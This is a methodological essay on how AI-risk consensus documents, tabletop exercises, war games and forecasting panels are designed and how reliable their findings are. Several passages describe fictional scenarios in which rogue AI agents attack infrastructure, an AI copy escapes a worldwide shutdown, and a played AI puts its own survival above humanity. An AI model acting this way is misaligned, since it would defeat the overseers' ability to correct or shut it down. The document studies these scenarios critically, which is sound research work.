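*AI Security Priorities* covers some of the same topics as the Singapore Consensus, but its organisers made their list differently. Gekker and colleagues put their 14 experts in small groups that followed the same guide, each with a trained facilitator and a note-taker. After a brainstorming session, the participants rated the 68 projects independently and then discussed their reasons. Gekker and colleagues describe no second round of ratings, so the scores show participants' views before that discussion. The ratings were not fully independent, since everyone had received the same pre-read and taken part in the brainstorming.

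The final report presents 18 priority areas. By a rough count, ten have a clear counterpart in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. For example, both documents recommend shared incident reporting, outside audits of AI systems, strict limits on what AI agents may access, and mathematical proofs that a system will not take certain actions. Three more could count either way. The other five have no clear counterpart. They include public-private partnerships, government vetting of company staff, and a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI.

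The omission is striking because the 14 experts ranked the deterrence strategy first for importance. The most likely explanation is that the Singapore text covers technical research and excludes research on policy. It also emphasises subjects on which rival companies and countries gain from cooperating, and several members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. In the version of the deterrence project that the security experts rated, the US government would make clear how it would respond to theft by other nations, for example by committing to sanctions. That proposal would have been very unlikely to survive a round of comments in Singapore, even if half the participants privately thought it a good idea.

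The Singapore document has priorities that are not among the 18 areas, such as preventing chatbots from reinforcing the harmful beliefs of vulnerable users and stopping AI systems from generating sexual images of children. Gekker and colleagues had asked their experts about security, so the experts had no reason to propose these.

The two exercises also treated popular subjects in opposite ways. The Singapore committee assembled its draft from existing agendas, so a subject was more likely to get in if many organisations already recommended it. Gekker and colleagues made one of their two rankings with a formula that penalises popularity:

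cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If three organisations already work on a problem, the formula divides the value of solving it by four, on the assumption that a newcomer would contribute an equal share. Crowded subjects therefore rank lower. Confidential computing, which protects code and data while a computer is using them, ranked fourth for importance with a score of 42.73, but its cost-effectiveness was 0.02, compared with 2.29 for the top project. A funder looking for neglected work would want the formula, while a government that wants to join an international effort might prefer Singapore's approach.

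### How independent are the two lists?

The two groups of experts were not fully separate, so the ten matches out of 18 are not fully independent confirmation of their conclusions. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jeff Alstott of RAND are both authors of *AI Security Priorities* and contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular and another author of *AI Security Priorities*, was an informal reviewer of the International AI Safety Report, on which the Singapore document draws.

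*AI Security Priorities* has 12 authors, and only one is listed as a contributor to either Singapore document. That overlap seems too small to explain ten matches. The overlap might be larger among the 14 people who rated the projects, but Gekker and colleagues describe them only by sector and expertise, so outsiders cannot check.

Shared reading probably explains more of the agreement between the two documents than shared people do. Both cite Anthropic's safety policy and a 2023 paper, co-written by Shlegeris, on AI control, the effort to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade supervision. The list of security projects included two labelled "AI Control", and control is one of the main areas of the Singapore text. Both sets of organisers also began with a list of ideas already circulating in the field, so some of the agreement existed before anyone met.

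The matches are therefore good evidence that specialists in AI safety and AI security draw on a shared set of ideas that includes incident reporting and audits. They are much weaker evidence that these are the best ideas, because both lists would omit any subject missing from the specialists' shared reading.

*AI Security Priorities* at least shows how closely its experts agreed. On the original scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread around the average, ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 across the 68 projects and averaged 0.89. Gekker and colleagues also published the spread of the converted scores for the leading projects, which is enough to work out how people rated some of them.

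Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy, which ranked first. The published figures fit just one combination of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2, an average of 4.0 on the original scale. Confidential computing, which ranked fourth, received four 5s and seven 4s, an average of 4.36. The deterrence strategy came first because the conversion made a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. On the original scale, it would have ranked below six of the other nine projects in the top ten.

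The first-place ranking looks fragile, since a couple of different ratings would have changed it. Readers can see this because the organisers published their numbers. The Singapore Consensus may contain priorities with equally uneven support, but nobody outside the process could identify them.

### Organisers and critics

The organisers have a good argument for making these documents. Davies quotes Max Tegmark, who helped to organise the Singapore conference and runs the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the Paris summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Tegmark said that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had sent people to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns and could do so without revealing commercial secrets. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, another member of the committee, called the text a promising sign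 at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

It is significant that people from competing companies, and researchers from both China and the United States, put their names to the same document. This is weaker than endorsement by their organisations, because the 2025 contributors took part as individuals. But a text that rivals can all accept may be more useful to a diplomat than a precise account of their disagreements. Singapore's officials also describe the Consensus as a common language for Southeast Asian countries and say it will change with feedback.

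The Singapore text is far more specific than the Paris declaration, which the experts Davies mentions called "devoid of any meaning". Their complaint reflects the usual criticism of consensus documents, that they lose content in reaching agreement. In places, the Singapore text also includes criticism of its own priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend research on scalable oversight of advanced systems, but warn that such methods could help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They also caution against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that does little for it. Some contributors are presumably more worried about this than others, but the text doesn't give a number.

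Another criticism is that the same few people speak for the field in several documents. Four of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee also have a role in the latest International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers. Two of the three lead writers of the Singapore text, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the Report. The Singapore text acknowledges the connection and describes itself as a complement to the Report. Still, a policymaker who finds the same claim in both should treat the two as roughly one source.

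The overlap is partly innocent, since few people know the subject well enough to write these texts and are willing to spend months on them, and experienced writers make fewer mistakes. But newcomers would be more likely to notice what the regulars take for granted. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that some people are missing. It was written in English, its contributors came from only some parts of the world, and it lacks the perspectives of the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

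Organisers could answer much of this criticism by collecting private ratings. The Asilomar organisers did something similar in 2017, when they surveyed every attendee about every version of every principle. The Singapore organisers could do the same for every research area and publish the averages, the spread and the number of people who left each question blank. The results would show whether agreement is as broad as they believe.

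## What can AI tabletop exercises show?

A consensus document records what experts are willing to say about a danger, so organisers who want to see how people would respond to that danger usually run a tabletop exercise. One research group has run hundreds of these exercises about advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Officials take part in the exercises and read the reports on them. How much weight a report deserves depends on which parts of the story came from the players and which from the organisers.

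### From scenario to debrief

The organisers write a scenario describing the crisis and the world it happens in, and give each player a role, such as minister, company head or adviser. The exercise runs in turns, which may each represent half a day or several months. A turn usually opens with new information, such as an intelligence report. The players discuss it and decide what to do, and in many exercises a judge, who is often also the facilitator, decides what happens as a result. At the end, the players drop their roles and discuss what they learned in a debrief. Somebody then turns the notes into a report.

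Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build very advanced AI, has all these parts. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes a typical session as four to five hours long, with four teams playing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) explains the rules. Each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides up its research effort. All the teams commit before they learn the others' moves, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides the results of every action, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power, and sometimes a die. Research advances along a preset chart of which AI abilities lead to which others.

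The record of a tabletop exercise with a judge contains both the players' choices and the judge's rulings. If a team tries to sabotage a rival's data centre and the judge rules that the sabotage failed, the attempt is evidence of how people behave in that role, but the failure reflects only what the judge thought likely or the result of a die roll.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are simpler. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion, and fictional staff offered possible courses of action. Each run took two hours and needed no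 preparation.

In turn one, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In turn two, a week later, the players learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

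RAND wrote both turns in advance, so a group that recommended shutting down networks in turn one still faced loose agents in turn two. This kept a judge's hunches from distorting the results, but the exercise didn't test whether anyone's plan would work.

The four groups were quite different.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
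| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and nine of the 12 players in run 3 were junior analysts. Only run 4 consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" thought without separating the runs, so readers can seldom tell whether a view came from a former deputy secretary or a junior researcher.

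The report's main finding is that the government needs to be able to quickly identify who is behind such an attack. This finding partly reflects the exercise's design. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in turn one and invited the players to consider who was responsible, so every group was bound to spend time on the question. If the scenario had named the attacker at the start, the same people would probably have spent that hour on something else, and the report might have opened with a different need.

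The finding may still be right. Investigators often take weeks to trace a real cyberattack, so the lack of information was realistic. But the four groups asked a question that the organisers had put to them, which gives someone who already doubted that attribution matters no reason to change their mind.

The players' reasons are more useful, because a reader can check them without trusting the exercise. If China had launched the attack, players wanted the United States to prepare immediately for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If an AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at the same time. The players also listed measures that depend much less on what RAND chose to hide, because they would help whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and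 isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Another finding is that the United States lacks a good way to shut down dangerous robots, vehicles and machinery. The scenario already had the government considering whether to switch off digital systems, but the doubts came from the players. Every group questioned whether the government could do it, and players did not know which systems to unplug first. An official could follow up by finding out whether any agency has a priority list, what the law allows, and whether manufacturers could switch off their machines remotely.

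One of the best ideas came up in only one of the four runs. Its players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems, which all the other responses relied on for coordination. They asked for a secure means of communication that would still work. So when an organiser is looking for ideas, counting how many groups raised each one is a poor way to rank them.

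Agreement between the groups is also weak evidence because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, using earlier discussions to sharpen later ones. The four groups therefore did not all have the same task, unlike the parallel panels in medicine. Something that came up in every run might have done so because of what the organisers learned from the first.

RAND's analysts also strongly influenced the report. Note-takers recorded the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they thought somebody should write, including any that the discussion only implied. Analysts who had watched the sessions then read the notes and decided which judgements had mattered most. An exercise that looks for missing capabilities and plans will nearly always produce a list of them, and leaves little room to conclude that existing arrangements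 are adequate. RAND could reduce this problem by asking each player, before the debrief, to write down privately the three things they had most needed, or to say that they had needed nothing. Two analysts could also sort the notes separately and publish how often they agreed.

The scenario largely determines the recommendations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus leads to a pandemic. These players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, whereas players in the cyberattack scenario had wanted rapid analysis of AI systems and sturdier infrastructure. Both requests are sensible, but a minister who can fund only one can't use the exercises to choose, because each group faced only one of the crises.

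RAND researcher Rich Girven writes that the goal of the exercises is preparedness, not prediction. The Robot Insurgency scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened in that period. This does not count against the exercise, because nobody had claimed that the attack was likely.

Other organisers prepare players more heavily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a symposium in Washington where participants studied the institute's research on AI risks, including failures of AI systems, before facing a scenario about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One attendee concluded, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". That is good evidence that this person knew of no plan, but finding out whether one exists would require asking the relevant agencies. Some emergency plans are secret, and most players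 in most exercises would not have seen them.

### Lessons from a game's own makers

The published lessons of Intelligence Rising are based on many more games than RAND's are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. But the lessons come from the recollections of those three facilitators, who had also designed the game. They wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who later led the Delphi study of AI risks.

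After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form on what had happened, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Before the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each then separately listed what decision-makers need to know about AI, which storylines recurred, and how their own views had changed. Finally, the three facilitators met to sort the items into groups and name the groups.

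Listing answers separately was a good step, for the same reason that medical panelists first rate items alone, but it could not make the answers independent because the three had spent years exchanging lessons from their games. Nobody had filled in the form for 26 games, so much rested on memory, and a game that ended in a nuclear crisis is easier to remember than one that ended in a dull treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and write that the facilitators were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

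The game is also meant both to explore how AI might develop and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and these purposes can conflict. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, describes a further aim of letting decision-makers test their assumptions. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they had thought. If players left expecting faster progress, the game had worked as intended, but it had given them no new evidence about the speed of AI.

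Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts. A game designed to persuade can be accurate, but players can't tell from playing it whether it is.

Some of the lessons depend heavily on facilitators' rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always required companies and countries to coordinate. But facilitators decided how safe each advanced AI system was, and the paper reports that they did this in different ways. A facilitator who expects racing rivals to neglect safety is likely to rule that a system built in a race is dangerous. The lesson may be true, but such rulings could have produced it even if it were false.

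Players' choices are better evidence. In almost every game, when a team was about to release the most powerful kind of AI, the facilitator explicitly offered the team the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team waited, which is striking because many of the players knew the arguments about AI safety well, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance.

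Despite this result, a real company might wait. The game gives each team victory conditions, so a team that held back might lose to one that didn't, and everyone knew the session would end by evening. Nobody would die if the system in the game went wrong, whereas a company's executives would face the possibility of real deaths, as well as lawyers, regulators and engineers who might resign. The finding suggests the hypothesis that people who understand a risk will still take it once they are in a race. Researchers could test this by changing the rules, for instance by dropping the victory conditions in half the games.

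The lessons about China need the most caution, because the games mainly show what Western players imagine China would do. Facilitators observed that players representing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But none of the 43 games took place in China; 34 were in Europe or the United States, one was in Singapore and eight were entirely online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that their mostly Western players felt less comfortable playing Chinese officials than Western ones.

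Domestic politics raise the same difficulty. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to undermine international agreements on AI. But the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other.

### The AI Futures Project's war game

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It has run more than 30 versions of a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, according to its *About Us* page. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

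The exercise starts in April 2027 of the group's story. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The group says it starts there because this is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

From there the endings vary, though most runs finish with superintelligence and all include cyberattacks. In some the governments hardly react, in others China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. This variety is useful because it shows players that the story is not fixed. But every run assumes the fast progress and the theft, so the runs can't show whether either is likely.

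More than a dozen earlier exercises informed the *AI 2027* forecast, which is now the starting point for new exercises. If a new exercise matches the forecast, the match does not independently confirm either one.

Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace set by *AI 2027*. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and Adler's character ended up putting its own survival above doing right by humanity when the two conflicted. Adler also notes that a human player can't think of the plans a superintelligence would. Using dice is more honest than letting the facilitator decide whether the AI is dangerous, since the organisers can state the odds. But the organisers still choose those odds, and changing them would change how many games end badly.

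In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, another player describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI openly went rogue, and the players shut it down worldwide by unplugging every server. But by the time they had finished, a copy had escaped to a few computers, and they lost. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone.

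Nobody played out that defeat. It reflects what the participants, who were interested in AI risk, believed about superintelligence, and many of them must have believed it before they arrived. Sceptics could have made the same moves, judged that a program hiding on a few computers was a nuisance, and concluded that they had won. The account does contain an idea worth examining, that by unplugging every AI the players also removed the ones that might have helped them fight the rogue copy.

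In a comment under *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played both the AI Futures war game and a shorter one called The Endgame wished that the simulation could respond accurately to players' creative strategies, instead of depending on the game master's time "to make quick ad-hoc calls". Relying on quick rulings is probably unavoidable in a game without detailed rules. A game master may have a minute to decide whether an export ban works, a question economists could debate for years.

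In the post, a game designer who had tested The Endgame criticises it for setting no explicit limit on what players could do in a turn, leaving this to the game master's discretion. The designer would give each faction a limited stock of computing power, talent and money. This would make rulings more consistent, though somebody would still have to choose the amounts.

The same designer noticed that the list of roles also matters. The Endgame had dropped the European Union because the people playing it found little to do, which left the United States and China as the only states. The designer suspected that a game with only two states may presuppose conflict between them. Players could report that Europe had played no part in the outcome, but only because the organiser had removed it from the game.

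A game adapted for a new topic keeps many of its original assumptions. *AGI animals wargame* describes a version of the AI 2027 exercise held in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Great-power conflict and food shortages repeatedly overrode the players' efforts for animals. That could be a good warning for campaigners, but it is also what one would expect from a game written about a race between great powers.

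*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sets out a plan for an online version of the game in which language models play the other characters, so that millions of people could eventually play it and better understand the risks. That is a reasonable aim for a team that believes the risks are severe. But players learn the designers' model of the world, and they may hold it more firmly than if they had read it in a report, because they feel they discovered it themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in players' beliefs, and moderators can shift a group's views with far less than a four-hour story.

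### Players who play themselves

Organisers can avoid some of the trouble with roles by letting people play themselves. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried this in early 2026 in a two-hour game (Kwa 2026). Three METR staff did their own jobs for two imaginary days, using imaginary AI systems that succeeded about half the time on well-defined tasks that would take a person 200 hours. Real systems at the time did so on tasks of about 12 hours. The players wrote down what they and their AI agents would do each hour, and Kwa, as game master, decided how well the agents did on less clear-cut work.

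Most of them estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as with existing AI. Kwa plays the number down, because optimism about how much would get done may have inflated it, and a short calculation shows how little it can support. Suppose, as Kwa does, that the speed-up grows as a power of the task length that AI can handle:

speed-up = (new task length ÷ old task length)^k

Task length rose about 17-fold. A speed-up of 3 then gives k = 0.39, since 17^0.39 is about 3, and a speed-up of 5 gives k = 0.57. If AI later handled tasks 100 times as long as at the start, the speed-up would be about 6 with k = 0.39 and about 14 with k = 0.57. The range comes from the impressions of three people after two simulated days.

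Kwa's account of the obstacles is more convincing. When agents could do the programming almost instantly, the players still had to wait for things agents couldn't speed up, such as data from human volunteers, long experiments and comments from colleagues. Kwa sketches a future project that takes 42 days, or about 1,000 hours, with agents working for only about eight of those hours. Anyone who has managed a research project can judge whether those waiting times are realistic. One player also expected that agents could shorten the delays by predicting what reviewers would say, an idea researchers could start testing now.

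The METR players knew their own jobs, so their choices probably resemble what they would really do. A cabinet minister who plays a cabinet minister has the same advantage, and RAND's fourth run came closest to that. The METR exercise is also rare because somebody can soon check its main estimate. Kwa expected such systems to arrive 12 to 18 months later, sometime in 2027.

### Changing one thing at a time

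Organisers can also turn a game into an experiment by running several versions and randomly assigning groups to them. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did something close to this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (*International Organization*, 2023). In their game, 580 players, in small groups, acted as the leaders of an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

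The researchers gave some groups a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system and told some that their own system was vulnerable. The games suggested that learning of this vulnerability created no immediate pressure to use nuclear weapons, although many strategists had feared that leaders who doubted their own systems would fire first, before they lost the ability. Groups that could hack their rival were more worrying, because confidence in the hack encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. But vulnerable groups were more inclined to delegate the decision to launch or to automate it, which could lead to an accidental war.

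This design works even though a game is artificial. Suppose players are more willing to attack in a game than in life, by the same amount in every version:

attacks seen in version A = real tendency in A + effect of it being a game

attacks seen in version B = real tendency in B + effect of it being a game

When the researchers subtract the result of one version from the other, any effect the game has on both cancels out, as the slant of a shared facilitation guide does. It doesn't cancel out if the game exaggerates the result of one version more than the other, for instance because players enjoy trying out a secret weapon. The researchers still can't tell from the difference how often a real government would attack.

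RAND could test its finding on attribution in the same way. At the start of turn one, it would tell half the groups who launched the cyberattack and leave the other half guessing, then ask every player privately what the government most needed. If both halves put attribution first, withholding the attacker's identity did not produce the finding. Smith and colleagues already plan similar runs in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or the government has invested in protecting infrastructure. They would only need to assign groups to the versions at random.

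The number of runs matters, though. With four runs, two of each version, the clearest possible result is that both groups in one version put attribution first and neither group in the other does. If the version made no difference and two of the four groups happened to put attribution first, chance would still produce a split this clean a third of the time, because there are only six ways to pick two groups out of four and two of them give a clean split. With ten runs, five of each version, and five groups putting attribution first, there are 252 ways and the chance falls below 1 per cent. Shenk and colleagues ran their scenario ten times, so RAND could easily run an experiment of that size, but it could detect only a very large effect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of groups that choose an option, an organiser would need about 90 groups for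 each version.

This is why most organisers don't run experiments. A study with 180 groups of ten would need 1,800 people, and few of them could be former senior officials. Organisers can learn more from fewer people by testing a large change, using smaller groups and collecting private answers.

*Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 report by Christopher Weuve, Peter Perla and colleagues for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, catalogues the ways war games fail, organised by parts of the game such as its objectives, scenario, players and analysis. Running a game as an experiment does not fix most of these failures. Even with perfectly randomised versions, a game can have the wrong players or an unclear purpose. If the organiser of an AI exercise wants to persuade, train and do research in the same afternoon, the exercise has a fault in its objectives before it begins.

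### Language models as players

Language models could in principle remove the shortage of players, since an organiser can run a game with them thousands of times, but they may not play as people do.

Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues tested this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). More than 100 national security experts worked in teams to play through a fictional US-China crisis, and language models played the same crisis. Overall, the models' choices agreed considerably with the humans', but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The differences depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between imaginary team members.

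Those imaginary discussions were poor, with far too much agreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its moves. A game cannot show much about conflict between roles if they all behave alike.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have since tried combining human and AI players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform in which language models can act as players, advisers or judges. In April 2025 six people played a game about an international crisis, each with an AI adviser chosen from a set including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist. The advisers mostly stayed in character. In earlier tests, however, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomacy even when its assigned character would not have,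 and the larger GPT-3.5 did this less.

Lamparth's models tended towards aggression, while Mistral 7B tended towards negotiation. The scenarios and instructions differed, but a researcher who had used only one of these models might have mistaken its tendencies for a finding about international politics.

The players liked their advisers, rating the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters of respondents said the AI had suggested a course of action they had not considered. These figures are possible only if four of the six players answered the survey, so "three-quarters" means three people. The game also had no comparison group without advisers. The results are therefore only tentative evidence that AI can widen the range of options players consider.

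All these models are old by now, and newer ones are much more capable and probably stay in character better. But greater capability does not necessarily make a model behave more like people do. A real cabinet misreads reports, protects its ministers' careers and gets tired, so a model that handles the crisis brilliantly could be a worse guide to what that cabinet would do. Researchers will have to repeat the comparison with human teams for each new model. Evidence from 2026 suggests that groups of models still have the weakness of agreeing more than the people they imitate.

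A model is a tempting choice of judge because it does not tire and applies the same standard in every run, but its slant would also be the same in every run. Ten thousand automated games with one judge would give a very precise estimate of that model's assumptions about escalation. Organisers could at least have several different models and a few human experts judge the same moves, and report where the rulings differ.

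### What a report on an exercise can claim

Exercises are good at finding gaps. If 11 people who have worked in government cannot say who has the authority to switch off a fleet of infected delivery robots, one run is enough to show that something is wrong. The organisers then need to check whether a plan exists elsewhere. This finding does not depend on how likely the scenario is, as long as it could happen.

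Exercises can also reveal options and side effects that nobody had considered, such as the need for a separate communications system or the danger of unplugging friendly AI along with the hostile one. These ideas are useful even if only one junior analyst raises them in one run, because others can examine the reasoning afterwards. Exercises also produce hypotheses, for example, that people who know the dangers will still release an AI system if a rival is close behind. Such a hypothesis is reason enough for a policymaker to commission research, but not to write a law.

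Exercises cannot show how likely an outcome is. If 3 of the AI Futures Project's 30 or so runs had ended in world war, it would be wrong to report a 10 per cent chance of war. Even if the players and judges had behaved exactly like real governments, that figure would apply only to a world that had reached the exercise's starting point. If the chance of getting there were 20 per cent, the chance of war by that route would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and the chance of war by other routes would have to be added. Players and judges also do not behave exactly like governments. For example, people who choose to take part in a war game may well prefer an exciting ending.

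An exercise also can't show what governments would do. The players usually don't hold the jobs they are playing, they have two hours where a cabinet might have a week, and they don't answer to voters, courts or allies. Using serving officials helps, because they know what their departments can and can't do. But even officials can't be sure how they would act in a real crisis, because in an exercise they don't have to live with the consequences of a decision such as shutting down the power grid.

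## Do structured forecasting panels reach better conclusions about AI?

Tabletop exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, so an official who needs a probability has to get it another way. If experts discuss the question until they agree on a number, that number will depend on who speaks first, who is most senior and who is impatient to finish. Structured forecasting panels use rules to weaken those influences.

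### The rules and what they are for

Suppose the institute asks its 24 guests how likely it is that an AI system will cause at least 50 deaths in a single event by 2030. Everyone first writes down an estimate alone, so nobody can copy a prominent guest. The institute then shows everyone the estimates and the written reasons for them, without names. Someone who says 30 per cent because hospitals are about to let AI agents set drug doses gets the same hearing whether they run a laboratory or joined one last month. Everyone then estimates again in private, so people can change their minds without having to admit it, and those who aren't convinced don't have to openly disagree with the rest of the group.

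In 2030 the institute can score the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who said 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, whereas in a discussion they may gain by exaggerating to pull the group their way.

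Delphi studies use everything except the scoring. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets participants talk between their two private estimates, which helps them clear up ambiguous wording. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method uses scoring to decide how much weight each expert's opinion gets. Each expert first estimates perhaps 20 quantities whose true values the organisers know, giving a low, a middle and a high figure for each. The expert should be 90 per cent sure that the true value lies between the low and high figures. If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about one of the 20 true values will fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. An expert who has eight values outside the range is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts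 who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

In a 1999 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Compared with the average judgment of people who had no contact with each other, they were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. Only eight studies compared Delphi with ordinary discussion groups, and many participants were students answering questions on which they had no expertise.

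Studies of the other two methods mostly don't compare them with ordinary meetings. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies that had used Cooke's method. When they tested the weights on questions they had not used to set them, the weighted average beat a plain average in 26 of the studies. However, Cooke was testing his own method, and the comparison was with a plain average rather than a meeting. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) used the IDEA protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Their estimates improved after discussion, and the pooled estimates nearly always beat individual ones, but the study had no comparison group that met without the protocol.

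This is decent evidence for using structured panels when the question resembles others with known answers. The evidence is weaker for AI catastrophes because none has happened, so organisers can't test forecasters on past cases and have to hope that people who predict other things well can also predict these.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether structured panels reach better conclusions by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another mixed team's reasoning and revised their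 forecasts once more.

Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for reasons that others found persuasive. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored until then, so for distant questions the organisers also asked people to predict other participants' answers, and rewarded them for getting close.

| Chance by 2100 (median) | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
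| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate of the extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

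Some of the gap probably comes from who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a leading priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously. The background material is a less likely explanation. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and this may have moved the experts towards that figure, but the superforecasters read the same list and gave far lower estimates.

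Comments from participants under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest why so little changed. One was on a team of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames, and never felt connected to them. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the question. Another wanted calls in which people could question each other's assumptions, and doubted that comment threads could replace them. Anonymity and written reasons protect people from pressure, but here they also seem to have made it easy for participants to ignore each other.

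Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the result for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

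People who predicted the other participants' views most accurately tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This only weakly supports the lower estimates, because someone can predict what a group believes without knowing whether the group is right.

The disagreement also made less practical difference than it appears to. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

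### Sceptics and worriers, eight weeks together

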